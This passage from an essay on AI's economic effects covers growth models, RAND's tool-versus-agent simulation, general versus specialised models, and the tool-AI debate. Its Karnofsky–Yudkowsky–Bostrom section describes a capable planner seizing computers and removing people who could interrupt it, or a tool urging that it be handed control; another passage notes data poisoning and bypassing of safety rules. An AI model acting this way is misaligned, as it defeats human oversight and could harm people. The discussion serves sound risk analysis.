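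Jones and Tonetti also calculate that American business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth if no further tasks had been automated after 1950 while existing machines kept improving. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57%. Both figures rely on a chatbot's reading of economic history, and the paper is a draft whose numbers may change. But they support the conclusion from the hospital example that improving machines for tasks they already do adds much less than automating tasks that people still do.

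They calculate surprisingly small gains from AI. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and making the tasks it performs infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5. They then suppose that AI does everything a person could do remotely with a computer, and does it with infinite productivity. That work makes up half of all paid work and is worth about a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, total output rises by 18%.

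The 18% gain assumes that the displaced office workers produce nothing, because Jones and Tonetti hold everything else constant. If those workers moved into the remaining work and were just as useful there, output would rise by another half, for a total gain of nearly 80%. Much of the difference between a modest gain and a large one therefore depends on whether office workers such as accountants can move into jobs such as nursing and electrical work.

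A system that did all this remote work would match people at most cognitive work, so it would count as AGI. By this arithmetic, it would still produce only a one-off gain as long as people had to do the physical work. AGI might therefore not produce explosive growth unless it also led to machines that could do the physical work.

Jones and Tonetti next model a feedback loop in which automation makes production cheaper, cheaper production funds more research, and research leads to more automation. They project the model into the future with two assumptions about machines.

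- **Machines improve as they have across American business,** 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth creeps up from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend.
- **Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry,** 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. If people have no essential tasks that are theirs forever, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which really means that the model has stopped describing anything possible.

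If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. On the slower assumption about machines, for about the first 75 years nobody could tell this economy from one heading for full automation.

Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists expect less growth than AI researchers do largely because they take weak links so seriously. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's approach but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to arrive sooner than Jones allows. This objection about timing could be right even if weak links work exactly as Jones and Tonetti describe, because their faster case is based on the history of computers, and AI may spread faster than computers did.

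*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that although growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one.

### Whether machines can run out of human tasks to learn

The answer depends on whether people will always have some essential task left. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide jobs into very small mental operations and rank these by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to perform them. Adding two numbers ranks near the bottom, while walking over rough ground ranks high, even though people find it easy. As computing gets cheaper, the complexity of the operations machines can perform grows exponentially.

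If the ranking of tasks has no top and enough work lies far up it, machines keep taking on harder tasks but people always have work, and wages can rise forever. If it has a top, machines eventually reach it and can do everything. Korinek and Suh give a reason to expect a top: the brain's computing capacity is finite, so nothing people do can need more than a finite amount of computation. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much it will cost to have machines do the hardest tasks. A society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people.

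*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes simulations of four futures. In the first, the difficulty of tasks has no upper limit, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the second and third, machines become able to do every task in 20 years or in five, which matches the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. Growth can then be about ten times as fast, especially in the five-year case, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, machines quickly take over much of the work and then face a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse in this case too, but later recover.

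In the fourth future, very fast growth can begin before machines can do everything. Once machines have taken over enough tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain and labour is no longer scarce. Each additional machine then adds as much to output as an additional worker would, and output grows about as fast as investment can supply machines. Eventually there are so many machines that people become the bottleneck again, so wages rise and growth slows. Until then, observers could easily believe that the economy had escaped its bottlenecks permanently.

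In these scenarios, as in Korinek's earlier ones, AGI means a machine that can do *all* human tasks. Even with such machines, growth eventually stops in the version of the model where production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as a scarce mineral.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30% in a single year. They offer three reasons to expect this if AI can replace workers across the economy.

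One mechanism is a feedback between output and ideas. If AI can do human work, a country can use its output to build more AI workers, including researchers. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output, and the additional researchers also find new ideas, so output more than doubles. The extra output makes an even larger expansion possible. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, which weakens the feedback. Using a published estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find in the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate as long as doubling all physical inputs raised output by at least 60%.

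Their next argument does not depend on new ideas. They estimate that the computing power needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. The estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be too low by a factor of ten, in which case explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years.

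The remaining argument needs only partial automation. If machines do 90% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. At 30% a year, that rise takes about 17 and a half years, so a one-off gain could meet the definition of explosive growth for that long while people still did a tenth of all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly regard this as their least robust argument, because it relies on the unlimited machine input discussed above. But it still shows that temporary explosive growth is possible without full automation.

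They then go through the objections and judge that each of the main ones is unlikely to block explosive growth by itself.

Land and energy will limit growth eventually. But by their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and built-up land covers little more than 1% of habitable land. Output could seemingly grow about 100-fold before these limits stop it, even with no gain in efficiency.

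Automation might also spread too slowly to cause very fast growth. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years would average only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible delay between the first large economic effects and full automation. They add that even if automation advances at a steady pace, most of the growth comes near the end, as in the example with 20 equal steps.

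Governments might also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to leak, because every country would have a strong reason to break them.

The most direct objection to the idea that AI could bring very large gains without AGI is that it may be too unreliable to work unsupervised. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth could plausibly be prevented if people had to keep a quarter of all tasks, many of them checking what machines do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were about a third. They consider both numbers pessimistic. Even then, by their formula, output would rise eightfold before the gains ended. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of 11% a year, far above what anyone counts as a large gain.

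Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against high confidence because their models extrapolate far beyond any economy that has existed. Multiplying their answers to the objections as if they were independent would also be wrong, because several objections become stronger at once if tasks turn out to be harder to substitute than expected.

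Mainstream economists now take such possibilities more seriously. On 13 July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published a short statement about preparing for AI's economic effects, warning that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. More than 200 people had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026).

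The signatories agreed only that this *could* happen, which is much weaker than a forecast. Acemoglu expects tiny gains over the next decade, but he signed because he wants to redirect AI away from replacing people. Axios attributes the broad support to the statement's short, vague text. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution ridiculed the statement, but he objected to policymakers steering a technology they don't yet understand, and he accepted that AI might have big effects. The statement is good evidence that economists no longer treat an economic transformation as fantasy, but it hardly helps in estimating how likely one is.

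### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

Unlike these models, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares an economy that allows autonomous AI with one that forbids it. In its Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that assist people and never replace them. In its Agent World, AI agents work on their own, do any job at least as well as people and can multiply. Sytsma presents the two worlds as the ends of a range and doesn't claim that either is likely.

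Both worlds start out the same in 2025. They differ in what counts as labour:

Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If there were one agent for every worker and ω were 1, labour would double and output would rise by 57%. With nine agents for every worker, output would be about four and a half times as high. Nothing comparable can happen in Tool World, where the population and workforce grow by well under 1% a year.

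The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys. Sytsma lets annual spending on hardware range from 0.3% to 10% of GDP, with prices falling by 15% a year until they reach a floor. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the amount of hardware.

Technology improves through research:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is the amount of research effort, and Sytsma sets λ so that TFP growth begins at 0.9% a year. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers work alongside human ones, and each counts as at least one human researcher. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. Sytsma writes that a higher φ makes ideas harder to find, but the printed equation implies the opposite. At his starting value of 0.45,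 progress slows under either interpretation unless research effort keeps growing, so the error probably has little effect on the overall results.

Because most of the numbers for AI are guesses, he ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time with different values drawn from wide ranges.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World |
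|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | about 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

The last figure is an average pulled up by a few runs with enormous growth. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years, though that is still a very big difference. Sytsma also estimates that forgoing agents until 2045 would cost the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP.

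Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the runs, but by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year. This happens when computing is scarce and the agents are inefficient. The gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of hardware can support, which is one of the numbers Sytsma calls highly speculative.

He reports that Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but that its advantage jumps sharply when they make up more than 90%. In different places, he describes that larger advantage in 2045 as more than 15, at least 25 and more than 30 percentage points a year. He concludes that partly automating research may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

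The jump is easier to understand by counting researchers. If the human researchers stay and each agent equals one of them, a 50% share of agents means twice as many researchers as before, a 90% share means ten times as many, and a 99% share means 100 times as many. This is the 1 / (1 − s) formula again, but for a different reason. Sytsma's model has no bottleneck tasks, so the growth comes from adding a vast number of agents, not from removing the last humans from the laboratory. The runs with the highest shares also have cheap and plentiful agents, which raise ordinary production as well.

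### What the RAND result depends on

Agent World grows faster than Tool World largely because of how Sytsma defines them. He calls this unsurprising, since only Tool World depends on a slowly growing human population.

Tool World is also poorer than it needs to be, because its production equation includes no direct help from AI to ordinary workers. AI raises output only by helping researchers, which adds 0.2 points a year. This leaves out the time that AI saves programmers, customer-support staff and office workers, on which all the estimates in the previous section depend. The equations also give AI tools the same effect on a researcher in 2045 as in 2025. If supervised tools added another half a point a year through ordinary work, the gain from tools would more than triple, to 0.7 points. The median gap between the two worlds would shrink from 2.6 points to about 2.1, so most of it would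 remain.

The assumption that agents replace people perfectly matters more. In Agent World, a shortage of nurses or electricians can't limit growth, because agents can do their work. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if agents and people complemented each other instead. Jones and Tonetti's results suggest how much lower it could be, since the economy in their model barely accelerates for decades when machines improve at the usual pace.

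He also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, and that no output is lost to unemployment or political conflict during the transition. These assumptions make sense for estimating an upper limit on the benefits. But the 3.8-point average gap can't show that building agents is worth the risk, because the calculation leaves out the risk.

The two worlds leave out an important kind of machine, one that does a single job on its own. A driverless lorry replaces its driver and makes its own decisions on the road, so it does too much to belong in Tool World, but it can't write software or look for new drugs, as a machine in Agent World could. The same goes for a warehouse robot, or for software that settles insurance claims without human approval. Together, such machines could free a large share of working hours, and the fixed-proportions formula would apply to them just as it would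 to AGI.

The models of weak links don't require one system to do many tasks either. Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated when a machine does it more cheaply than a person, whether or not that machine can do anything else. In principle, even a fully automated economy could run on many thousands of specialised systems. But somebody would have to build one for every task, including the rare and awkward ones, and rebuild it whenever the work changed. Growth models don't show whether that could ever be cheaper than using one general system for every task, because that depends on engineering costs.

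## Whether specialised systems can compete with general ones

Whether one general model would be cheaper than a separate system for every task depends mainly on how many tasks there are. Suppose one specialised system costs f to build, so that N tasks cost N × f. A general model costs F to build and then a to adapt to each task, which covers writing instructions, connecting the model to a company's records and testing the results. Its total cost is F + N × a, so it is cheaper when

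N > F / (f − a)

If, for illustration, F is $1 billion, f is $1 million and a is $50,000, the general model becomes cheaper at about 1,050 tasks ($1 billion ÷ $950,000).

| Number of tasks | Specialised systems | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 million | $1.005 billion |
| 1,050 | $1.05 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 10,000 | $10 billion | $1.5 billion |

The break-even point is sensitive to f, the cost of a specialised system. If better tools cut f to $100,000, the break-even point rises to 20,000 tasks, and below $50,000 the general model is never cheaper. General models also go out of date quickly. If a developer had to spend the $1 billion again each year and redo every adaptation, while specialised systems lasted five years, the break-even point would be about 6,700 tasks.

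Somebody else has already paid to develop the general model, so a firm that wants software for a single task compares $50,000 plus usage fees for using that model with $1 million for a specialised system. Thousands of firms can each make that choice without anyone asking whether the general model was worth the initial $1 billion.

### Running costs, errors and rare tasks

The clearest advantage of specialised systems is that they cost less to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at Nvidia, puts the cost of running a language model with 7 billion parameters at a tenth to a thirtieth of that for one with 70 to 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

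Suppose the general model costs 1 cent per use and the specialised system costs a twentieth of that. The specialised system saves 0.95 cents per use, so it needs 100 million uses to repay the extra $950,000 spent on building it. A large bank that screens card payments might reach that number within weeks, while a firm that drafts 400 contracts a year never will.

The Nvidia researchers concede that a provider can keep a general model's hardware busy with requests from everywhere, whereas a specialised model may sit idle and still need staff to maintain it. They regard the balance of costs as unsettled. However, *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) points out that a small model can partly make up for its size by working through a problem at greater length. In one example, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion on a set of mathematics problems by making more attempts. The extra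 attempts raise the running cost, but a small model costs less to build, so a specialised model may be worth having even for a task that comes up rarely.

Errors can matter more than either cost. If the general model gets 3% of cases wrong, the specialised system gets 1% wrong, and each mistake costs $2 to fix, the general model's extra errors cost 4 cents a use. The specialised system then pays for itself after about 19 million uses instead of 100 million. With the error rates reversed, it would never pay for itself. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that general models were less accurate on average than models built specifically to match medical terms to entries in standard catalogues, and that the general models had a high rate of invented answers.

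The case for general models rests largely on rare tasks. An economy might have 1,000 common tasks, each worth $10 million to automate, and 20,000 rare ones worth $200,000 each. If each specialised system cost $1 million, firms would automate only the common tasks, for a net gain of $9 billion, and leave the rest to people. A general model that cost about $2 billion and could do everything would yield a net gain of about $12 billion, or about $3 billion more. The break-even formula puts the difference at about $19 billion because it includes the $21 billion cost of building a specialised system for every task, even those not worth automating that way.

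Bottlenecks could make that advantage much larger. Suppose the common tasks take up 80% of working hours and the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. By the formula in the previous section, automating the common tasks would eventually raise output to five times its original level, and automating half of the rare ones as well would raise it to ten times that original level. Specialised systems could therefore increase output greatly and still miss much of the possible gain, because each remaining task is too rare to justify the cost of building a system for it.

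### The case for specialisation

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) is the most direct defence of specialised systems, with four arguments drawn from computer security, engineering, economics and sociology.

The security argument is that large models trained on everything are easier to attack. Developers can protect the privacy of training data by adding a little random noise to every parameter, and models with more parameters need more noise. Attackers can also plant poisoned data to corrupt a model, and developers defend against this mainly by discarding unusual examples. Honest examples already vary enormously in a model with many parameters, so planted ones are harder to spot. Training for many uses also means collecting text from all over the web, including dubious sources. A model that accepts long and varied instructions gives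 users more ways to bypass its safety rules.

Part of this argument concerns size more than generality. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves note that a recommendation system can do one job and still have trillions of parameters. But the points about mixed data and open-ended instructions apply to general models in particular, and should be counted in the cost of errors.

Engineers have long built complex systems from modules that each do one thing. They can test a module separately, replace it if it fails and give it only the access it needs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite SHA-256, a standard function for checking that data have not changed, which specialists have been able to study for decades because it does so little. These benefits are a good reason to divide a system into parts, but a part can contain a general model. For example, a company can give a general model only invoices and no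 access to the internet.

From economics, they cite Adam Smith's pin factory, where productivity rose as each worker took on a smaller part of the job. Smith added that the size of the market limits specialisation. The break-even calculation shows the same limit for software, since a task needs enough users to repay f. They also cite David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, by which a less capable producer should still specialise in what it does least badly. Ricardo's result depends on the better producer having limited time. Developers can run as many copies of a general model as their hardware allows, so his argument for weaker specialists holds only while computing power is scarce.

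Finally, they argue that specialised trades form professional bodies, which set standards and settle disputes. They contrast this with company towns, where one employer also ran the shops, schools and housing. These towns mostly failed. The comparison raises a reasonable worry about power concentrating in a few AI companies, but it provides little evidence about which software does a job better.

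El-Mhamdi and colleagues also set out the opposing case. Boredom and injury, the usual objections to narrow work, do not apply to software. Technology companies profit from joining products together because each makes the others more useful. Stein's paradox, a statistical result, shows that when estimating three or more separate quantities, combining the data gives a smaller expected total error than estimating each one alone. El-Mhamdi and colleagues respond that this result does not account for the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. It also guarantees an improvement only in the total, so a specialist can still be better at its own task.

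### Whether adaptable intelligence is an alternative to AGI

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and argue that even people are not general. They argue that evolution equipped people for a narrow set of tasks, which people mistake for the full range of possible tasks. Magnus Carlsen is by many accounts the best human chess player in history, yet an ordinary computer program beats him easily. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

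Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides may be right, because they measure generality differently. The dispute doesn't affect the economic question, since AGI, as defined earlier, only has to match people at work that people do.

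Their argument for specialisation relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. A system with a fixed amount of computing power should therefore do better by concentrating on a few tasks. They also cite cases where learning one task makes a model worse at another. Their preferred example of success is AlphaFold, whose designers built it around a single problem. They doubt that a system built to fold proteins and also to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

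But the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to learn, and paid work is much less varied. Contracts, invoices and medical notes all use language and arithmetic, so a model can gain from learning them together. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with another when the two share a structure. They also note that some large models send each request to a specialised subset of their parameters. If that counts as specialisation, a general-purpose model can be specialised too, and the argument is no longer a reason to prefer separate systems.

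They propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They say the closest existing definition is one by François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests, but Chollet calls what he is defining general intelligence.

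For the question of whether to forgo AGI, SAI is mostly another name for it. AGI only has to match people at most cognitive work, whereas an SAI must be able to surpass them at *all* work, so it would qualify as AGI once it had learned enough jobs. A real alternative is possible if the developer keeps the system that learns and uses it to produce finished specialists that can't learn anything else, which is close to Eric Drexler's proposal for "comprehensive AI services". The developer would still have a general system, but customers would never handle it.

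### What specialised systems have earned

Specialised systems have produced some of the best results in AI. AlphaFold predicts far more protein structures than laboratories could ever determine by experiment. Weather models trained on decades of records can produce a global forecast in minutes, a job that otherwise takes a supercomputer. The value of these achievements is hard to price because scientists and the public get most of the results free, and the benefits appear elsewhere, such as in a new drug or a harvest brought in before a storm.

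El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite Google's advertising revenue of about $238 billion in 2023 as a sign of how valuable narrow recommendation and advertising algorithms can be. That total overstates what the algorithms contribute, since advertisers are also paying to reach the large audiences of Google's search engine and YouTube. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' other example, the investment platform Aladdin, managed $21.6 trillion in 2020, but that was the value of clients' assets, not income from the software.

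Jones and Tonetti traced the use of mostly specialised machines, including industrial robots, in American business since 1950. This history is probably the best evidence that such machines can deliver a large productivity gain over several decades, but it also shows how slow the process can be when engineers have to design a new machine for each job.

Buyers have adopted general models much faster than specialised ones. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold in nine months, to an annual rate of more than $10,000 per developer. Spending reflects what a company expects to gain, which may differ from the actual value of the extra code.

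### Finance and medicine

In 2023 the data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on both financial and general text. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, and with much smaller models that other researchers had trained for a single task. The table gives the best result for each kind of model on a scale of 0 to 100.

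| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news and posts are positive or negative | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Picking out names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how named people and firms are related | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
| Answering linked questions about a company's figures | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

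GPT-4 beat the finance model on every task they shared except picking out names. The single-task models did far better, winning three of the five comparisons, but they could be fragile. One scored 82.7 at picking out names after being trained on similar financial agreements, while the same kind of model scored only 17.2 after being trained on general text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of this danger, which they call hypertelia, a biologist's term for an organ so overdeveloped that it becomes a burden.

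A general model also beat a specialised one in medicine the same year. Google had made Med-PaLM 2 by giving one of its general models further training on medical questions. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, got better results from GPT-4 without retraining it. For each exam question, they showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers it had written itself. They then asked the question several times, reordering the answer choices, and took the most common reply. On questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors with this method than the best specialist system and was the first to score above 90%. The researchers worked at Microsoft, the main investor in GPT-4's developer, OpenAI, but they held back a fifth of the questions until the end and found no drop in performance on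 them.

Exams are a poor guide to practice. Later comparisons are closer to real work, but their results conflict. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a study from the hospital system NYU Langone in which three general models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that doctors use to look up treatments. Part of the study used public test questions that the general models may have seen in training. The more convincing part used 100 questions from practising physicians, and three physicians graded each answer without knowing its source. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and demanded a retraction, but the researchers stood by their results.

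Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was about 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The same margin was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources.

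OpenEvidence ran this survey under a plan agreed with the outside researchers, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14 points on an independent set of questions. The choice of questions may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's users, whereas the NYU questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, so each kind of tool did better on questions that people had chosen to ask it.

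Adam Rodman, a physician interviewed by Spichak, uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and takes tricky cases to a general model. This fits the cost comparison, in which specialised tools suit frequent, predictable tasks and general ones suit the rest. Another doctor prefers OpenEvidence partly for its references and a layout designed for clinicians, which supports Acemoglu's complaint that general-purpose tools are a poor fit for skilled workers. None of these studies measured whether patients got better.

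### Small models for routine steps

Much of the work inside a single AI agent is routine. An agent that books travel may call a language model dozens of times to read a date, fill in a form or choose which program to run next. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a paper by Nvidia researchers, argues that small models can handle most such steps, and that a model trained to use one format makes fewer mistakes than a large one that knows many. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, reports that the Nvidia researchers looked at three open agent programs and estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls made to large ones. It also describes a model with 8 billion parameters that chose software tools more successfully than one with 402 billion.

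If all calls originally cost the same and small models handled 55% of them at a twentieth of the cost, the total bill would fall by about 52%. The large model would still account for nearly all of the remaining bill. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and a large one for long documents, complicated reasoning and decisions that affect safety.

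To make these small specialists, a company first runs its agent on a large general model and records the requests and answers. It removes private information, sorts the records into recurring tasks and uses them to train a small model for each task, typically with 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Sometimes the small model is trained to imitate the large one. The specialist is cheap because a general model has already produced examples for it to learn from, and because the small model usually began with broad training on ordinary text. Without general models, companies could still build specialists, but f would be much higher.

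### General models that companies sell for one purpose

Many products fall between specialised and general systems. A developer adapts a general model to one job by training it further or by adding instructions, data and software. Such products are easily mistaken for specialised systems because they are sold for one purpose. Spichak reports that many hospitals are introducing assistants for physicians that run on general-purpose models. These assistants look like medical devices, but the same models also write software and plan holidays.

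Suppose a market has 100 AI products, of which 20 are general assistants and 80 do a single job, and that 60 of those 80 have a general model inside. A ban on general models would remove 80 products, although only 20 are labelled general. A better test than the label is whether the maker could move the same model to another field by changing its instructions and data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do, and by that standard all 80 single-job products are specialised. Their test makes sense for judging how easily a customer could misuse a product, but not for judging whether the product could exist without a general model.

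Tests of medical models suggest that most of a tuned model's ability comes from its general training. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared medical models with the general models they came from on critical reading of scientific papers, and found a statistically significant difference for only one pair. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on clinical cases, and the general-purpose models consistently beat the medical ones, although the medical models did well for their size. A medical model also did well for its size in *From Small to Large* (2026), where MedGemma 27B, a medical version of one of Google's general models, answered 84.7% of questions correctly and beat two larger general models. Tuning seems more useful for getting a given level of skill from a smaller, cheaper model than for exceeding the best general ones.

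For medical images, specialist models have a clearer advantage at first. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that they often did better on the kinds of image they had trained on, but that general models frequently matched or outperformed them after modest further training. Only the general models received this extra training, so the comparison shows how easily a hospital could adapt one, but not which kind would do better if both were trained further.

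The tuned general model therefore counts against the claim that specialised systems alone can supply AI's gains, because it does much of the work credited to specialisation and needs F as well as a. But it supports the broader claim that the gains don't need AGI, since a model small enough to run on a laptop can be useful in many trades and still fall far short of people at most cognitive work. These products could stay on sale under a ban on AGI, but most would be lost if the ban extended to general models.

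The same cost formula gives developers a reason to keep making their models more general. If a company's model serves 20,000 tasks, cutting the cost of adapting it from $50,000 to $10,000 per task saves $800 million, which the company could spend on a better model. A model that needed no adapting would be learning new jobs by itself, as AGI would. But a further cut from $10,000 to $1,000 would save only $180 million, so adaptation costs alone might not give a company enough reason to develop AGI. Developers would gain more from a model that could do work no current model can do at any price, and much of that work consists of long jobs that a system would have to complete with little help.

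## Whether useful systems have to act on their own

Autonomy, the ability to finish long jobs with little help, is separate from generality. A driverless lorry acts on its own despite being specialised, while the user of a general-purpose chatbot still makes the decisions. So even if AI's productivity gains require general models, they may not require autonomous ones.

### Tools that recommend and agents that act

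In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) made an early and influential case for keeping even AGI a tool. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the institute, a small organisation that hoped to make AGI safe by giving it the right goals. He thought it had overlooked the tool design, which he considered safer.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data at hand. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the latter. Karnofsky thought this would probably be possible for AGI too, because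 nearly all existing software could run that way.

He also answered some likely objections. A tool that lacks data can recommend collecting more, and people can stop reviewing particular kinds of collection once these have proved safe. A program that improves itself can stop after a set number of rounds and leave behind a better tool. Another objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, and he replied that the remedy was security against such people. He conceded a good deal here, because he defended tools as sufficient without showing that people would be content with them.

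Eliezer Yudkowsky, the organisation's best-known researcher, replied that an instruction such as "Just make suggestions - don't do anything!" leaves out most of the difficulty. A planner can't check every possible action in a hard problem, so one that outdid people would have to invent its own methods for finding good plans. Researchers took about 30 years to produce such a method for the Rubik's Cube, a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. The planner would also have to explain its answers, because if it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm this by reading the sequence. Designers might score plans by how well users understand or like them, but such scores can favour a misleading explanation over an honest one.

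Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for permission. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds, without waiting for anyone's approval. People mostly notice the programs that do wait. He accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, but thought building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

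The philosopher Nick Bostrom added another objection in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the essayist Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Suppose a programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to search for a way to achieve it. If the search is powerful, the software may also have to plan the search itself, including what data to gather and how much computing to use. A plan that scores well might begin by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt the work, and software that manages its own search could start on that plan before a person has seen it. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to design an agent deliberately, so that programmers can see its goals.

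A milder version of the argument doesn't assume that the AI acts secretly. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, including the AI itself. A tool asked how to run a factory may therefore recommend that the owner let it run the factory. The owner can refuse, but refusing is harder if the recommendation is correct.

Bostrom's argument applies to very capable planners with open-ended access to computing, not to every tool. It shows that leaving out the "execute" step doesn't guarantee safety. It doesn't show that tools would be less useful than agents, which is the claim that matters for the economic gains.

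### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Eric Drexler (2019), gives the most developed account of an economy that has very capable AI but doesn't need an AGI agent. Drexler thinks it is misleading to imagine advanced AI as an artificial mind. Companies build AI systems to perform services, meaning tasks for a client, and he expects these services to expand until they cover practically everything. He calls the result comprehensive AI services.

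A service, in Drexler's sense, has limits on its purpose, its resources and the time it takes. His main example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and a narrow task. Karnofsky confined AI to giving advice, whereas some of Drexler's services are agents, such as the software that drives a car. He wants each agent's job to have limits.

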